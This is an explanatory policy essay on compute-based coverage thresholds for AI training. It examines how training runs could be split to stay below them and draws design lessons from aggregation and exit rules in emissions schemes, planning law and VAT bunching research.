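# Compute thresholds for AI training and the splitting of training runs: design lessons from emissions schemes

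## What is a coverage threshold, and what does splitting do to it?

A coverage threshold is the level of a measured quantity at which a legal duty begins to apply. A factory may have to report its emissions once they exceed a set number of tonnes a year, and a shop may have to register for sales tax once its turnover passes a set sum. Since 2023 some governments have set thresholds of this kind for artificial intelligence, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities or protect it against theft.

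Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. If a developer trains a model in one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the law applies. But the developer could instead split the training into three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations each. The first job trains the model on a third of the data and saves the result, the second continues from there, and the third finishes the training. Together, the jobs use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and produce the same model, but each is well below the threshold. If the threshold applies to each job separately, the law covers none of them.

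Splitting means dividing one activity into parts so that each part stays below a threshold. Splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid a compute-based rule is called compute structuring, after the "structuring" of bank transactions, in which a customer breaks one large transaction into several small ones to avoid triggering the bank's automatic reports to the regulator. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) drew the parallel in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud companies could help to enforce AI rules. They expected the incentive to disguise large jobs to grow as the most advanced models become more lucrative.

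A run can also be split without any bad faith, though. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta released openly. The system regularly saved the model's state so that training could resume after a failure. Under a law that treated every uninterrupted job as a separate run, this one run would count as hundreds.

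### The four choices in a threshold

Setting a threshold involves four choices: a quantity to measure, a level, a counted unit (the thing whose total the law compares with the level) and a period over which to add up the quantity. Drafters sometimes leave one or two of these choices implicit, and those are the ones that cause trouble later. The EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large online platforms, is a useful comparison because its four choices are easy to identify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites the Act as a precedent for using a simple number as a first filter.

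| Choice | The compute example | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Operations used in training | Active recipients of the service in the EU |
| Level | 10^26 | 45 million |
| Counted unit | One computing job | One platform or search engine |
| Period | From the start of the job to its end | An average month |

Heim and Koessler treat where to set the level as the key question. Splitting works through the other two choices and leaves the level and the quantity unchanged. In the opening example, the counted unit was the job, so the developer divided the work into more jobs. If the unit were the company, two companies could each carry out 6 × 10^25 operations on the same model, one after the other.

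A developer can split a training run between accounting periods just as easily, even by accident. Suppose a law counts each model separately but totals its operations by calendar year. If a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations proceeds evenly from the start of October to the end of March, about 6 × 10^25 fall in each year, and the model stays below the threshold in both.

The remedy is an aggregation rule, which defines the separate pieces the law adds together before comparing the total with the threshold. A rule that adds all the jobs that trained the same model, whenever they ran, would count the full total in both the three-job example and the October-to-March example. The rule can also be too broad. A company that trains fifty unrelated small models at 3 × 10^24 operations each has used 1.5 × 10^26 in total, and a law that added up everything the company did would treat it like the developer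 of one very large model. Most of the difficulty in writing a compute threshold is in counting split training runs together without also combining unrelated models.

### How to count the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform each second. In Heim and Koessler's illustration, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The choice of unit matters in a statute because it determines whether a threshold applies to a piece of work (FLOP) or to a machine, regardless of what its owner does with it (FLOP/s).

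The machine that trains a large model is a cluster, a set of AI chips networked to work on one job. The cluster behind Llama 3.1 405B held about 24,000 chips in a single building, in eight groups of 3,072, and the training run used up to 16,384 of them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, but the connections between groups had much less capacity. So even within one building, someone could argue that each group is a separate cluster.

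A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, from two numbers: the parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token in a forward pass, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the next prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains in an appendix that the backward pass computes two sets of quantities, each of which takes about as many operations as the forward pass. That adds 4 operations. The approximation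 leaves out a part of the calculation called attention, which typically made up less than a tenth of the total for the models in that paper.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieved in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act, allow either method in their annex. With 16,384 chips at about 400 trillion FLOP/s each, Meta's cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second, and at that rate it would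 need about 67 days of continuous use to reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

The formula best suits "dense" models such as Llama 3.1, in which every parameter is used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, and by convention only that fraction is counted. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. Counting only the active parameters, training on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give about 4 × 10^25, thirty times as much, so a drafter should specify which number to use.

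Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from a score on each, also uses more compute than the standard formula gives. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds two forward passes to the ordinary training compute, one to generate the answers and one to check them against a reference copy of the model. Each forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter, so the total is roughly 10 operations per parameter for each generated token instead of 6.

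A definition can settle most of these ambiguities. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent either way in a developer's estimate. But splitting a run into three equal parts cuts the figure compared with the threshold by two thirds, and splitting it into ten cuts it by nine tenths, however carefully the developer measures it.

### Why a developer would want to stay below the line

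Most compute thresholds create what economists call a notch, where a small increase in activity brings a large jump in cost or obligation. *Buenas Notches*, an article in the *eJournal of Tax Research*, gives the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Someone whose earnings rise just past the limit loses eligibility altogether. An ordinary tax bracket has a gentler effect, because the higher rate applies only to the income above the bracket's threshold. Under a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer that increases a training run from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26 operations goes from having no obligations under the rule to having all of them.

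People respond by bunching, so unusually many of them end up just below the threshold. In the simplest theory, nobody should be just above a notch, because anyone there would do better by moving down a little. But *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) points out that some people do appear in that range. A separate empirical literature covers whether firms bunch below regulatory thresholds, and by how much.

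A developer who plans a run above the threshold has three options: accept the duties, train a smaller model, or split the run. Training a smaller model is real downsizing, and may well be an intended effect of the threshold. Heim and Koessler count this as a strength of training compute as a measure, because a developer who uses less compute with the same design and training method will generally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. They conclude that compute is relatively hard to circumvent.

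That argument holds for downsizing but not for splitting. The developer in the opening example gave up no compute or capability, yet the figure compared with the threshold fell. A compute threshold is therefore hard to circumvent only if the law's aggregation rule adds up the right compute.

Downsizing and splitting probably appeal to different developers. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations can get below the threshold by giving up about 5 per cent of the compute, which will hardly change the model. One planning 10^27 would have to give up nine tenths of it, so splitting is more tempting, provided that dividing the work costs less than the duties do. If this is right, a cluster of models just under 10^26 would mostly be evidence of downsizing. Splitting need not produce such a cluster. The three jobs in the example each used 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

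*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the threshold must stay harmless. Downsizing makes the threshold rely more on the second condition, because the law doesn't cover the smaller model. Splitting undermines the first if a developer can do the work of one large cluster on several small, unmonitored ones.

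### Where the comparison with emissions holds, and where it fails

Emissions schemes are a useful comparison because their drafters also had to decide what to add together before applying a threshold. Compute thresholds are partly similar, since both rely on a physical quantity that an outsider can check against something the firm has to buy, which is fuel for emissions and chip time for compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends compute as a means of regulation for governments that choose to regulate the inputs to AI.

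Both fields also have a few very large actors and many small ones that regulators would rather leave alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and a tenth of that for 10^25. A threshold that high spares university laboratories and most start-ups without a written exemption. This similarity weakens over time, because Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so more developers will cross a fixed threshold.

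The comparison between compute and emissions fails because their totals mean different things. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted. One plant that emits 120,000 tonnes therefore does about as much damage as three plants that emit 40,000 tonnes each, whether or not the three are connected. A scheme can add up emissions by site, company or country, and each total is a meaningful measure of harm. The choice among them depends largely on administrative convenience and fairness.

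With compute, the worry is about what a single model can do. If a developer trains three separate models with 4 × 10^25 operations each, it gets three models with roughly the abilities of any 4 × 10^25 model, and none as capable as a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26. But if three jobs of that size all train the same model, their operations should be added together, because that model has had 1.2 × 10^26 operations of training.

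A closer environmental parallel is a contaminant in a lake, where the concentration matters. According to Heim and Koessler, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether some concentration of contaminants has passed a set level. Three barrels of solvent may be tolerable if they are spread across three lakes but not if they all go into one, even if they go in on different days or belong to different people.

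So an aggregation rule for compute has to add up the compute used for each model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer should, as a general rule, count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Ownership and location still matter as evidence and for deciding who has the duty to comply, but they don't determine which compute counts. Annual totals suit emissions because a plant that emits heavily this year will usually do so next year, when the scheme will measure it again. A model, however, retains the capabilities it gained from earlier compute, so a job from two years ago may still belong in the total.

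The contrast is less sharp once a model is in use. Heim and colleagues note that the compute used to run a model rises with the number of copies running and their speed, and harm from the volume of use could add up much as emissions do. Addressing that harm would require a different threshold from one on training.

Tracking the computation used for one model is harder for a regulator than adding up a company's sites. A cloud provider's billing records show how much computation a customer has bought, but Heim and colleagues observe that this total is only an upper bound on any single job. The same chips over the same months could have carried out one large training run, a dozen small ones, or no training at all.

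## How do emissions schemes decide who is covered?

Some emissions schemes add up the machines on a site before applying a threshold. Others add up a company's sites, a group's companies, or all the wells that one operator has in a geological basin. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which has one of the most detailed rules, has since 2005 required the operators of power stations and large factories to hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Operators receive some allowances free and buy the rest. Crossing the threshold takes a plant from accounting for none of its emissions to accounting for all of them, a jump that economists call a notch.

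### The EU test for a plant that burns fuel

The European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) applies its coverage test to installations, so the first step is to establish an installation's boundary. The Directive defines an installation as a stationary technical unit where someone carries out a listed activity, together with any directly associated activities on the site that have a technical connection with the listed activity and could affect emissions and pollution. A boiler that supplies steam to the paper machine next door would normally belong to the same installation as the machine. The current wording of the Directive's aggregation rule dates from 2023.

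That definition does not depend on ownership. The Directive separately defines the operator, who must comply, as whoever runs or controls the installation. If a company sold one of its boilers to a sister company but left it connected to the same steam pipes, the boiler would still be part of the installation under the definition's wording.

Once the boundary is clear, the operator looks up each unit's rated thermal input, which is the rate at which it can burn fuel at full load, measured in megawatts (MW) of heat. The operator then adds up the ratings of all the units in the installation that burn fuel, leaving out any rated under 3 MW. The Directive lists boilers, turbines, furnaces, kilns, dryers, engines and flares among these units. If the total is more than 20 MW, the EU ETS covers the installation.

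Two imaginary plants show how much the 3 MW exclusion matters.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers | 9, 8, 4 and 2.5 MW | 9, 8, 2.9 and 2.9 MW |
| Actual capacity | 23.5 MW | 22.8 MW |
| Capacity that counts | 21 MW | 17 MW |
| Covered? | Yes | No |

Plant B has 97 per cent of Plant A's capacity, and both could burn fuel at a rate above 20 MW. But the EU ETS does not cover Plant B, because its two small boilers are each rated below 3 MW and count as zero, which leaves a counted total of 17 MW. If they were rated at 3 MW each, the counted total would rise to 23 MW and the plant would be covered, although its real capacity would have grown by only 0.2 MW.

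The exclusion presumably saves operators from having to list every small heater on a large site, but it also creates a second threshold within the first. Ten boilers of 2.9 MW each can burn fuel at a combined rate of 29 MW and still count as zero towards the site's total. A compute rule that ignored jobs below a certain size when adding up a training run would have the same weakness, and it would be worse in practice because a computing job is much easier to divide than a boiler. Whether firms choose equipment to stay below such thresholds is an empirical question.

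The EU uses the 3 MW exclusion only to decide whether a plant is covered. Once an installation exceeds the threshold, its emissions permit must include every unit that burns fuel, except those that incinerate hazardous or municipal waste. Plant A's 2.5 MW boiler, which didn't count towards the 21 MW, is therefore covered along with the other three. This is sensible because it keeps the test simple without leaving gaps in what the operator must report. It also makes the notch steeper, since the megawatt that takes a plant over the threshold brings in its small units as well as its large ones.

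### Activities with their own thresholds

Burning fuel is only one of the listed activities. For many others, the threshold is a production capacity: 20 tonnes a day for glass (measured by how much the furnaces can melt), 2.5 tonnes an hour for iron and steel, and 500 tonnes a day for cement clinker made in rotary kilns. Some activities, such as making ammonia, nitric acid or primary aluminium, have no threshold, so every installation that carries them out is covered.

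The European Union also adds capacities together, but only within the same category of activity at the same installation. Two glass furnaces that can each melt 12 tonnes a day count as 24 tonnes and exceed the threshold. The EU doesn't add the capacity of a 12-tonne glass furnace to that of a 12-tonne paper machine, because they fall into different categories. If a fuel-burning unit serves an activity with a production threshold, that threshold takes precedence over the 20 MW test in deciding whether the installation is included.

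The system also has exclusions that don't depend on size. It leaves out any plant, or part of a plant, used for research or for testing new products and processes, and any installation where sustainable biomass produced more than 95 per cent of average emissions over the previous five-year period. The research exclusion depends on what the equipment is for, which an inspector can't read off a nameplate, so it requires different evidence from the capacity test.

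### Why capacity and not yearly emissions

The EU charges for emissions but mostly decides coverage by capacity, and boilers with the same capacity can emit very different amounts. At about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of gas, a 20 MW gas boiler emits roughly 35,000 tonnes if it runs at full load all year, but about 1,200 tonnes if it is a backup that runs for 300 hours.

Capacity nevertheless has practical advantages as a test. An installation needs a permit before it starts to emit, and the operator already knows its capacity by then, whereas yearly emissions are known only afterwards. Capacity also stays the same through a mild winter or a fall in orders, so a plant doesn't move in and out of the system when its output changes. An inspector can check capacity by looking at the equipment, without relying on the operator's fuel records.

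The drawback of using capacity is that the scheme also covers plants that hardly run. The EU has a separate exemption for some of these plants. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), member states may exclude installations that emit less than 2,500 tonnes a year, which could include the backup boiler in the example. Capacity therefore determines coverage by default, but member states can exempt a plant if its measured emissions are low enough.

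A compute threshold can likewise be set in FLOP/s, which corresponds to a boiler's rating, or in FLOP, which corresponds to the fuel burned. A regulator could find out a cluster's speed before any training began. But a threshold based on speed would cover a large cluster that never trained a large model, and it would miss a slow cluster that ran long enough to train one.

### Planes, ships and fuel suppliers

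An aircraft has no fixed site, so aviation emissions are counted by operator. Commercial operators are exempt if they operate fewer than 243 flights in each of three consecutive four-month periods (just under two flights a day) or emit less than 10,000 tonnes a year. Non-commercial operators are exempt only if they emit less than 1,000 tonnes a year.

A commercial airline needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be exempt, so an airline with 240 flights in each period, or 720 a year, is exempt whatever it emits. At 20 tonnes a flight, it would emit 14,400 tonnes a year. The number of flights is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of emissions when some flights are much longer than others.

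A European Commission proposal published in July 2026, which is not yet law, would replace the flight count and the distinction between commercial and non-commercial operators with a single emissions limit of 1,000 tonnes a year. The Commission explains that operators of business aircraft have largely escaped the system because they fly too seldom or emit too little. Under the proposal, operators could no longer stay outside the system by flying a small number of long routes or by qualifying for the more generous commercial limit.

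For shipping, the general size threshold of 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume) applies to each ship separately. Two ships of 4,000 are not added together because they have the same owner. To cover smaller ships, the Commission's proposal would extend the system to certain categories of vessel between 400 and 5,000, instead of adding up the tonnage of each fleet.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Directive* (2026) keep the 20 MW threshold for fuel-burning installations and leave the 3 MW exclusion unchanged. The Commission considered a lower threshold, which would have brought in more small installations, but rejected it as disproportionate because a second trading system, ETS2, will cover most of those emissions.

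ETS2 covers fuel burned in buildings, road transport and small industry, and the European Commission expects it to be fully operational in 2028. Unlike the other schemes, it counts fuel at the supplier. The regulated supplier is generally the firm that owes excise duty on the fuel, such as the keeper of a tax warehouse, and it must account for the emissions its customers will cause. The owner of a small boiler has no threshold to stay below, because the supplier has already counted the fuel.

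Plant B's two 2.9 MW boilers keep it out of the main system, but ETS2 would probably cover the fuel it buys, and the supplier would probably pass on the cost. Dividing the plant's capacity among more boilers would not reduce that fuel bill. The EU can therefore use a rather crude threshold for installations, provided that ETS2 works as planned. A law with no such backstop needs a more careful aggregation rule.

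### A group-level test in the same market

Allowances are traded, so the carbon market also has rules against market abuse. For example, a company about to close a large power station knows that demand for allowances will fall. The rules require large participants to publish such inside information, but exempt participants too small to affect the price.

The market abuse rules that the UK took over from the EU and now applies to its own carbon market set thresholds for the corporate group as a whole. One article, *Minimum thresholds of carbon dioxide and rated thermal input*, sets them at 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and 2,430 MW of rated thermal input. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) A participant that burns fuel is exempt only if it is at or below both thresholds.

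The total includes every business that the participant, its parent or a related undertaking owns or controls, and any business whose operations one of them is responsible for, "in whole or in part". A group with 100 installations of 25 MW each has a total of 2,500 MW and exceeds the second level, even if each installation belongs to a different subsidiary. The words "in part" appear to let one jointly run plant count towards the totals of two groups.

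The same boiler can thus count toward two totals. Emissions trading rules count it with the other units on its site, while market abuse rules count it with everything the group runs, because the two sets of rules address different harms. A boiler's emissions affect the climate in the same way whoever owns it, but the power to move a price and the value of knowing something early depend on how much one decision-maker controls.

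A compute law could also need a group total. Adding up compute separately for each model makes sense if the concern is what each model can do. But if the concern is how much computing power one company controls, that method would miss a company that trained a hundred models of moderate size.

### Wells, corporate groups and companies elsewhere

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large emitters to report their emissions but doesn't charge for them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it under Part 98 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In many industries, a facility must report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, though in some industries it must report however little it emits. A facility is, broadly, the equipment under common ownership or control on one property or on adjacent properties, even if a public road separates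 them.

Part 98 adds a capacity screen for facilities whose only relevant emissions come from burning fuel. The owner needs to calculate yearly emissions only if the units' combined rated heat input is at least 30 million British thermal units an hour, or about 8.8 MW. This spares small sites a calculation that would almost certainly put them below the reporting threshold.

The ordinary definition of a facility would fail for oil and gas production, where a company may have hundreds of wells scattered over a region. Suppose a company has 300 wells that each emit 100 tonnes a year. Together they emit 30,000 tonnes, which is above the 25,000-tonne threshold, but no single well comes near it. For onshore production, Part 98 therefore treats all the wells that one company owns or operates in the same geological basin, with their associated equipment, as a single facility, even if the wells are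 not adjacent or connected.

Of the emissions rules described here, the basin rule is the most like an aggregation rule for computing jobs spread over several sites. The normal unit, a plot of land, had little to do with how the industry works, so the drafters replaced it for that industry. But the basin rule still depends on common ownership or operation. If two unrelated companies each emitted 15,000 tonnes from 150 wells in the same basin, neither would have to report.

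In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting under the programme for most industries and to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. The proposal targeted the provisions described here, but they remain useful as examples of drafting whatever happens to the programme.

Australia sets thresholds for both individual facilities and corporate groups. Under its National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007, a corporate group must report if one of its facilities emits 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in a financial year, or if the group emits 50,000. The Act also sets facility and group thresholds for energy produced or consumed. A group that meets only a facility threshold reports on that facility alone, while a group that meets a group threshold reports on all its facilities.

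South Korea's emissions trading scheme also has two thresholds, 25,000 tonnes a year for a single workplace and 125,000 for a company. It applies them to average yearly emissions over three years, so a modest dip in one year may not bring an emitter below the threshold. For example, a workplace that emitted 27,000, 27,000 and 22,000 tonnes has an average of about 25,300 and stays above it.

Pairing a site threshold with a company-wide one limits what a business can gain by splitting. In Australia, a group with two facilities emitting 24,000 tonnes each is below both thresholds, but a third facility of that size raises its total to 72,000 tonnes and all three are covered. In South Korea, a company could have five workplaces of that size (120,000 tonnes) before a sixth put it over the threshold. However finely a business divides its sites, it is covered once its total reaches the higher threshold.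 The EU's 20 MW test has no company-wide total, so a firm could own any number of separate 19 MW plants without being covered.

The ratio of the group threshold to the single-site threshold determines how much splitting a scheme tolerates. With a ratio of two, as in Australia, the group threshold catches many businesses that simply have several medium-sized sites. A ratio of five catches fewer of these businesses but leaves more room for splitting.

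### How a firm leaves

A scheme also needs a rule for covered firms that fall back below the threshold. Without one, a firm near the threshold may move in and out of the scheme every year, or arrange to be below it on the day when coverage is assessed.

The EU's rule is meant to protect firms that cut their emissions. Suppose an installation is covered because it exceeds 20 MW, and its operator brings it to 20 MW or below by changing the production process to reduce emissions, for example by replacing a gas boiler with an electric one. The operator may choose to stay in the system until the end of the current five-year period or the next one. An operator that made the change in 2027 could stay until the end of 2030 or 2035. Covered installations may receive free allowances, which a plant with lower emissions can sell, so without this option a firm could lose money by cutting its emissions.

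The operator can decline this right, so it does not stop a firm from leaving as soon as its capacity falls. That may be tolerable when the threshold is based on capacity, because scrapping a boiler is expensive and visible, and the firm would have to install another to return to its old level of production.

Yearly emissions change much more easily, and the American rule is correspondingly stricter. A single year above 25,000 tonnes is enough to bring a facility in. It can stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, after three consecutive years below 15,000, or if it closes the operations that caused the emissions. A plant that reported 26,000 tonnes and then cut its emissions to 24,000 would go on reporting for five more years.

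The shorter wait for larger reductions makes sense because they are less likely to be year-to-year fluctuations. A facility at 24,000 tonnes could easily exceed the threshold again the next year, while one at 14,000 probably won't. In Australia, a registered corporation has to keep reporting until the regulator removes it from the register, even for a year in which it meets no threshold.

Exit from coverage is a smaller problem for a trained model than for a factory. The total compute used to train a model can't fall, so a law that counts all of it never has to decide when the model has dropped back below the threshold. A law that counts compute by company or by year would still need a rule for exit, because a developer could train one very large model and then nothing comparable for several years.

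| Scheme | Quantity | Level | Counted unit | Period | Exit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, fuel burning | Rated thermal input | More than 20 MW, ignoring units under 3 MW | Installation | None, since capacity is a standing figure | After a process change that cuts emissions, the operator may stay in for the current five-year period or also the next |
| EU ETS, commercial airlines | Flights and emissions | At least 243 flights in a four-month period, and at least 10,000 tonnes a year | Aircraft operator | Three four-month periods for flights, one year for emissions | No waiting period |
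| UK market abuse rules | Emissions and rated thermal input | More than 6 million tonnes, or more than 2,430 MW | Corporate group | Preceding year | No waiting period |
| US reporting programme | Emissions | 25,000 tonnes in many industries | Facility, or all of a company's wells in one basin | Calendar year | Five years below 25,000 tonnes, three below 15,000, or closure |
| Australian reporting scheme | Emissions, with parallel tests for energy | 25,000 tonnes per facility or 50,000 per group | Facility and corporate group | Financial year | Reporting continues until the regulator removes the corporation from the register |
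| South Korean trading scheme | Emissions | 25,000 tonnes per workplace or 125,000 per company | Workplace and company | Average of three years | The government designates companies afresh for each trading phase |

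## Do firms restructure to stay below a threshold?

A firm near a coverage threshold gains from splitting when the compliance cost it saves exceeds the cost of splitting plus the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it:

gain = compliance cost saved − cost of splitting − (chance of a fine × size of the fine).

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical $200 million project would have to spend $5 million to comply with a law. Splitting the work to avoid the law would add 2 per cent to the budget, or $4 million, and carry a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, which costs $0.1 million on average. The developer would therefore save an average of $0.9 million by splitting. Doubling the compliance cost would raise that saving to $5.9 million, while doubling either the budget or the percentage added by splitting would turn it into a $3.1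 million loss. Doubling the fine or its probability would reduce the saving only to $0.8 million.

| Change (all amounts in $ million) | Saved | Cost of splitting | Expected penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Compliance cost of 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Overhead of 4 per cent | 5 | 8 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| Budget of 400 | 5 | 8 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| 20 per cent chance of a fine | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
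| Fine of 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The fine hardly matters here. Even if the regulator caught every case, a $1 million fine would only cancel the gain from splitting, and with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to be $10 million. The overhead matters much more. The gain disappears if the overhead is 2.45 per cent, but would more than triple to $2.9 million if engineers cut it to 1 per cent.

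The calculation assumes that a developer who is caught only pays the fine. If the regulator can also make the developer comply, the developer loses the $5 million saving whenever the regulator detects the split. The gain from splitting then falls to $0.4 million, and it disappears once the chance of detection reaches one in six. In this example, the power to order compliance reduces the gain more than doubling the fine would.

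If the compliance cost is fixed, firms have less reason to split a training run as its budget grows. On a $1 billion project, a 2 per cent overhead from splitting is $20 million, four times a compliance cost of $5 million. But the compliance cost may also grow with the project, for example if the law delays a product that would earn millions of dollars a week.

### Solar farms at 49.9 megawatts

Solar developers in England responded to a threshold in planning law by keeping projects just below it. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm with a capacity above 50 MW needed consent from central government, a more complex and expensive process than the local council approval available to smaller farms. Solar Power Portal's *Infrastructure planning order puts legislation in place for higher solar NSIP threshold* describes a "planning dead zone" between 50 and 150 MW, where developers did not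 think the national process was worth its cost. The trade body Solar Energy UK counted 174 English projects, built or planned, at 49.9 MW and none between 50 and 99.9 MW.

That count comes from an industry that stood to gain from a higher threshold, but the government gave much the same account. In Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generation) Order 2025* (2025), a minister said that panels had become more efficient since 2008, so mid-sized farms could now exceed 50 MW, and that many developers were capping their projects just below that size. The UK government now applies the national process in England only to solar farms above 100 MW.

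Most of this looks like real downsizing. A developer who built 49.9 MW on a site with room for 60 gave up about a sixth of the possible capacity, and the minister complained about sites and grid connections that could have been put to better use. But we can't tell from the trade body's count whether any of the 174 farms is half of a larger project split between neighbouring sites.

Firms could also misreport their capacity. In the Planning Inspectorate's *General Advice 00312*, an enquirer questioned a solar farm declared at 49 MW. The plans included 205,656 panels, which at that total would average only about 238 watts each, and the enquirer suspected that the true total was above 50 MW. This was an allegation, not a finding, and the answer depends partly on where capacity is measured. Panels produce direct current, which inverters convert into alternating current for the grid. PV Tech's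 *UK government eyeing changes to its planning regime for 50MW+ solar sites* describes a government proposal to measure capacity at the inverters. A farm with 60 MW of panels behind 49.9 MW of inverters would then be below a 50 MW threshold without any false statement.

The higher threshold provides a way to test why projects clustered at 49.9 MW. Frankham's *6 months on Opportunities and risks for medium utility scale solar developers* (2026), a consultancy's market review, discusses how developers can seek council approval for projects of 51 to 100 MW, the range that used to be empty. If new projects move into this range, the old planning rule probably caused the cluster. If they stay at 49.9 MW, something else, such as the size of the available grid connections, would have to explain it.

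### How economists estimate bunching

A large number of firms just below a threshold suggests that some are deliberately staying below it. To test this, economists compare the number with a counterfactual, a smooth curve that estimates how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold.

*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to British firms. A firm must register for value-added tax (VAT), and charge it to customers, once its taxable turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004/05 to £81,000 in 2014/15. The researchers linked VAT returns to company tax records, giving about 3.5 million yearly observations of 968,353 companies.

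They first subtracted each year's threshold from each company's turnover, so that the threshold was at zero in every year, and counted the companies in each £1,000 band. Then they fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands from £14,000 below the threshold to £24,000 above it, where firms might have changed their behaviour. They chose those limits so that the surplus of firms below the threshold roughly matched the shortage above it, since a firm that moves down leaves a gap where it would have been. Extending the curve across the omitted bands gave the counterfactual, and the measure of bunching was

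bunching = (observed firms − predicted firms, in the omitted bands below the threshold) ÷ average predicted firms per omitted band.

The result was 1.361, with a standard error of 0.202. This means that if the curve predicted 1,000 firms per band, there would be about 1,361 extra firms below the threshold. This is probably an underestimate, because turnover in company tax records differs slightly from turnover under the VAT rules, which makes the spike less sharp.

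A threshold produces less avoidance when coverage brings some benefit. On average, 43 per cent of companies below the VAT threshold had registered voluntarily, and almost half of those in this position in 2004/05 were still registered and below the threshold three years later. Registered firms can reclaim the VAT on their purchases, which is worth a lot to those that buy many supplies and sell mainly to other registered businesses. Among firms unlikely to register voluntarily, bunching was stronger for those that sold mostly to consumers or had low input costs.

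The estimate can't show how the extra firms came to be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is £80,000. One firm turns away customers and has a turnover of £79,000 instead of £85,000. Another has a turnover of £85,000 but reports £79,000. The owner of a third, with a turnover of £158,000, divides it into two companies with £79,000 each. All four companies fall in the same £1,000 band. Liu and colleagues found some signs of under-reporting, but their data didn't allow them to separate real reductions from evasion, and they didn't try to. They also left out companies in VAT groups, which are under common control and file a single return, and treated the rest as independent, so a business that its owner had divided would look like two small ones.

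The gap in firm sizes above the threshold is a better clue to whether firms have split. A firm that shrinks or under-reports slightly started just above the threshold, but one that splits in two could have started anywhere up to twice the threshold. Splitting also creates new companies, which researchers can trace if the data record who owns them.

### Japanese companies that divided

The best evidence on splitting comes from Japan's introduction of VAT in April 1989. The rate was 3 per cent, and companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified calculation. In most industries, this treated the value a company added to its purchases as 20 per cent of its sales, so the company owed 0.6 per cent of sales. A company whose true figure was 35 per cent, roughly the average in manufacturing, would have owed 1.05 per cent under the ordinary calculation.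 At the threshold, the simplified method saved such a company about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year. A similar company with sales of 1 billion yen could save twice that by splitting into two equal companies.

Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, used a survey of about 14,800 corporations a year to study corporate groups headed by listed companies. He compared the distribution of sales in 1988 and 1990, after reweighting the 1990 companies to match those of 1988 in industry, age, region and size. The concentration of companies at the threshold rose by 12.4 per cent, and changes in the mix of companies explained hardly any of the rise. With the mix held constant, companies with sales between 560 million and 1,080 million yen became scarcer, roughly where one would expect to find businesses that could gain by splitting in two.

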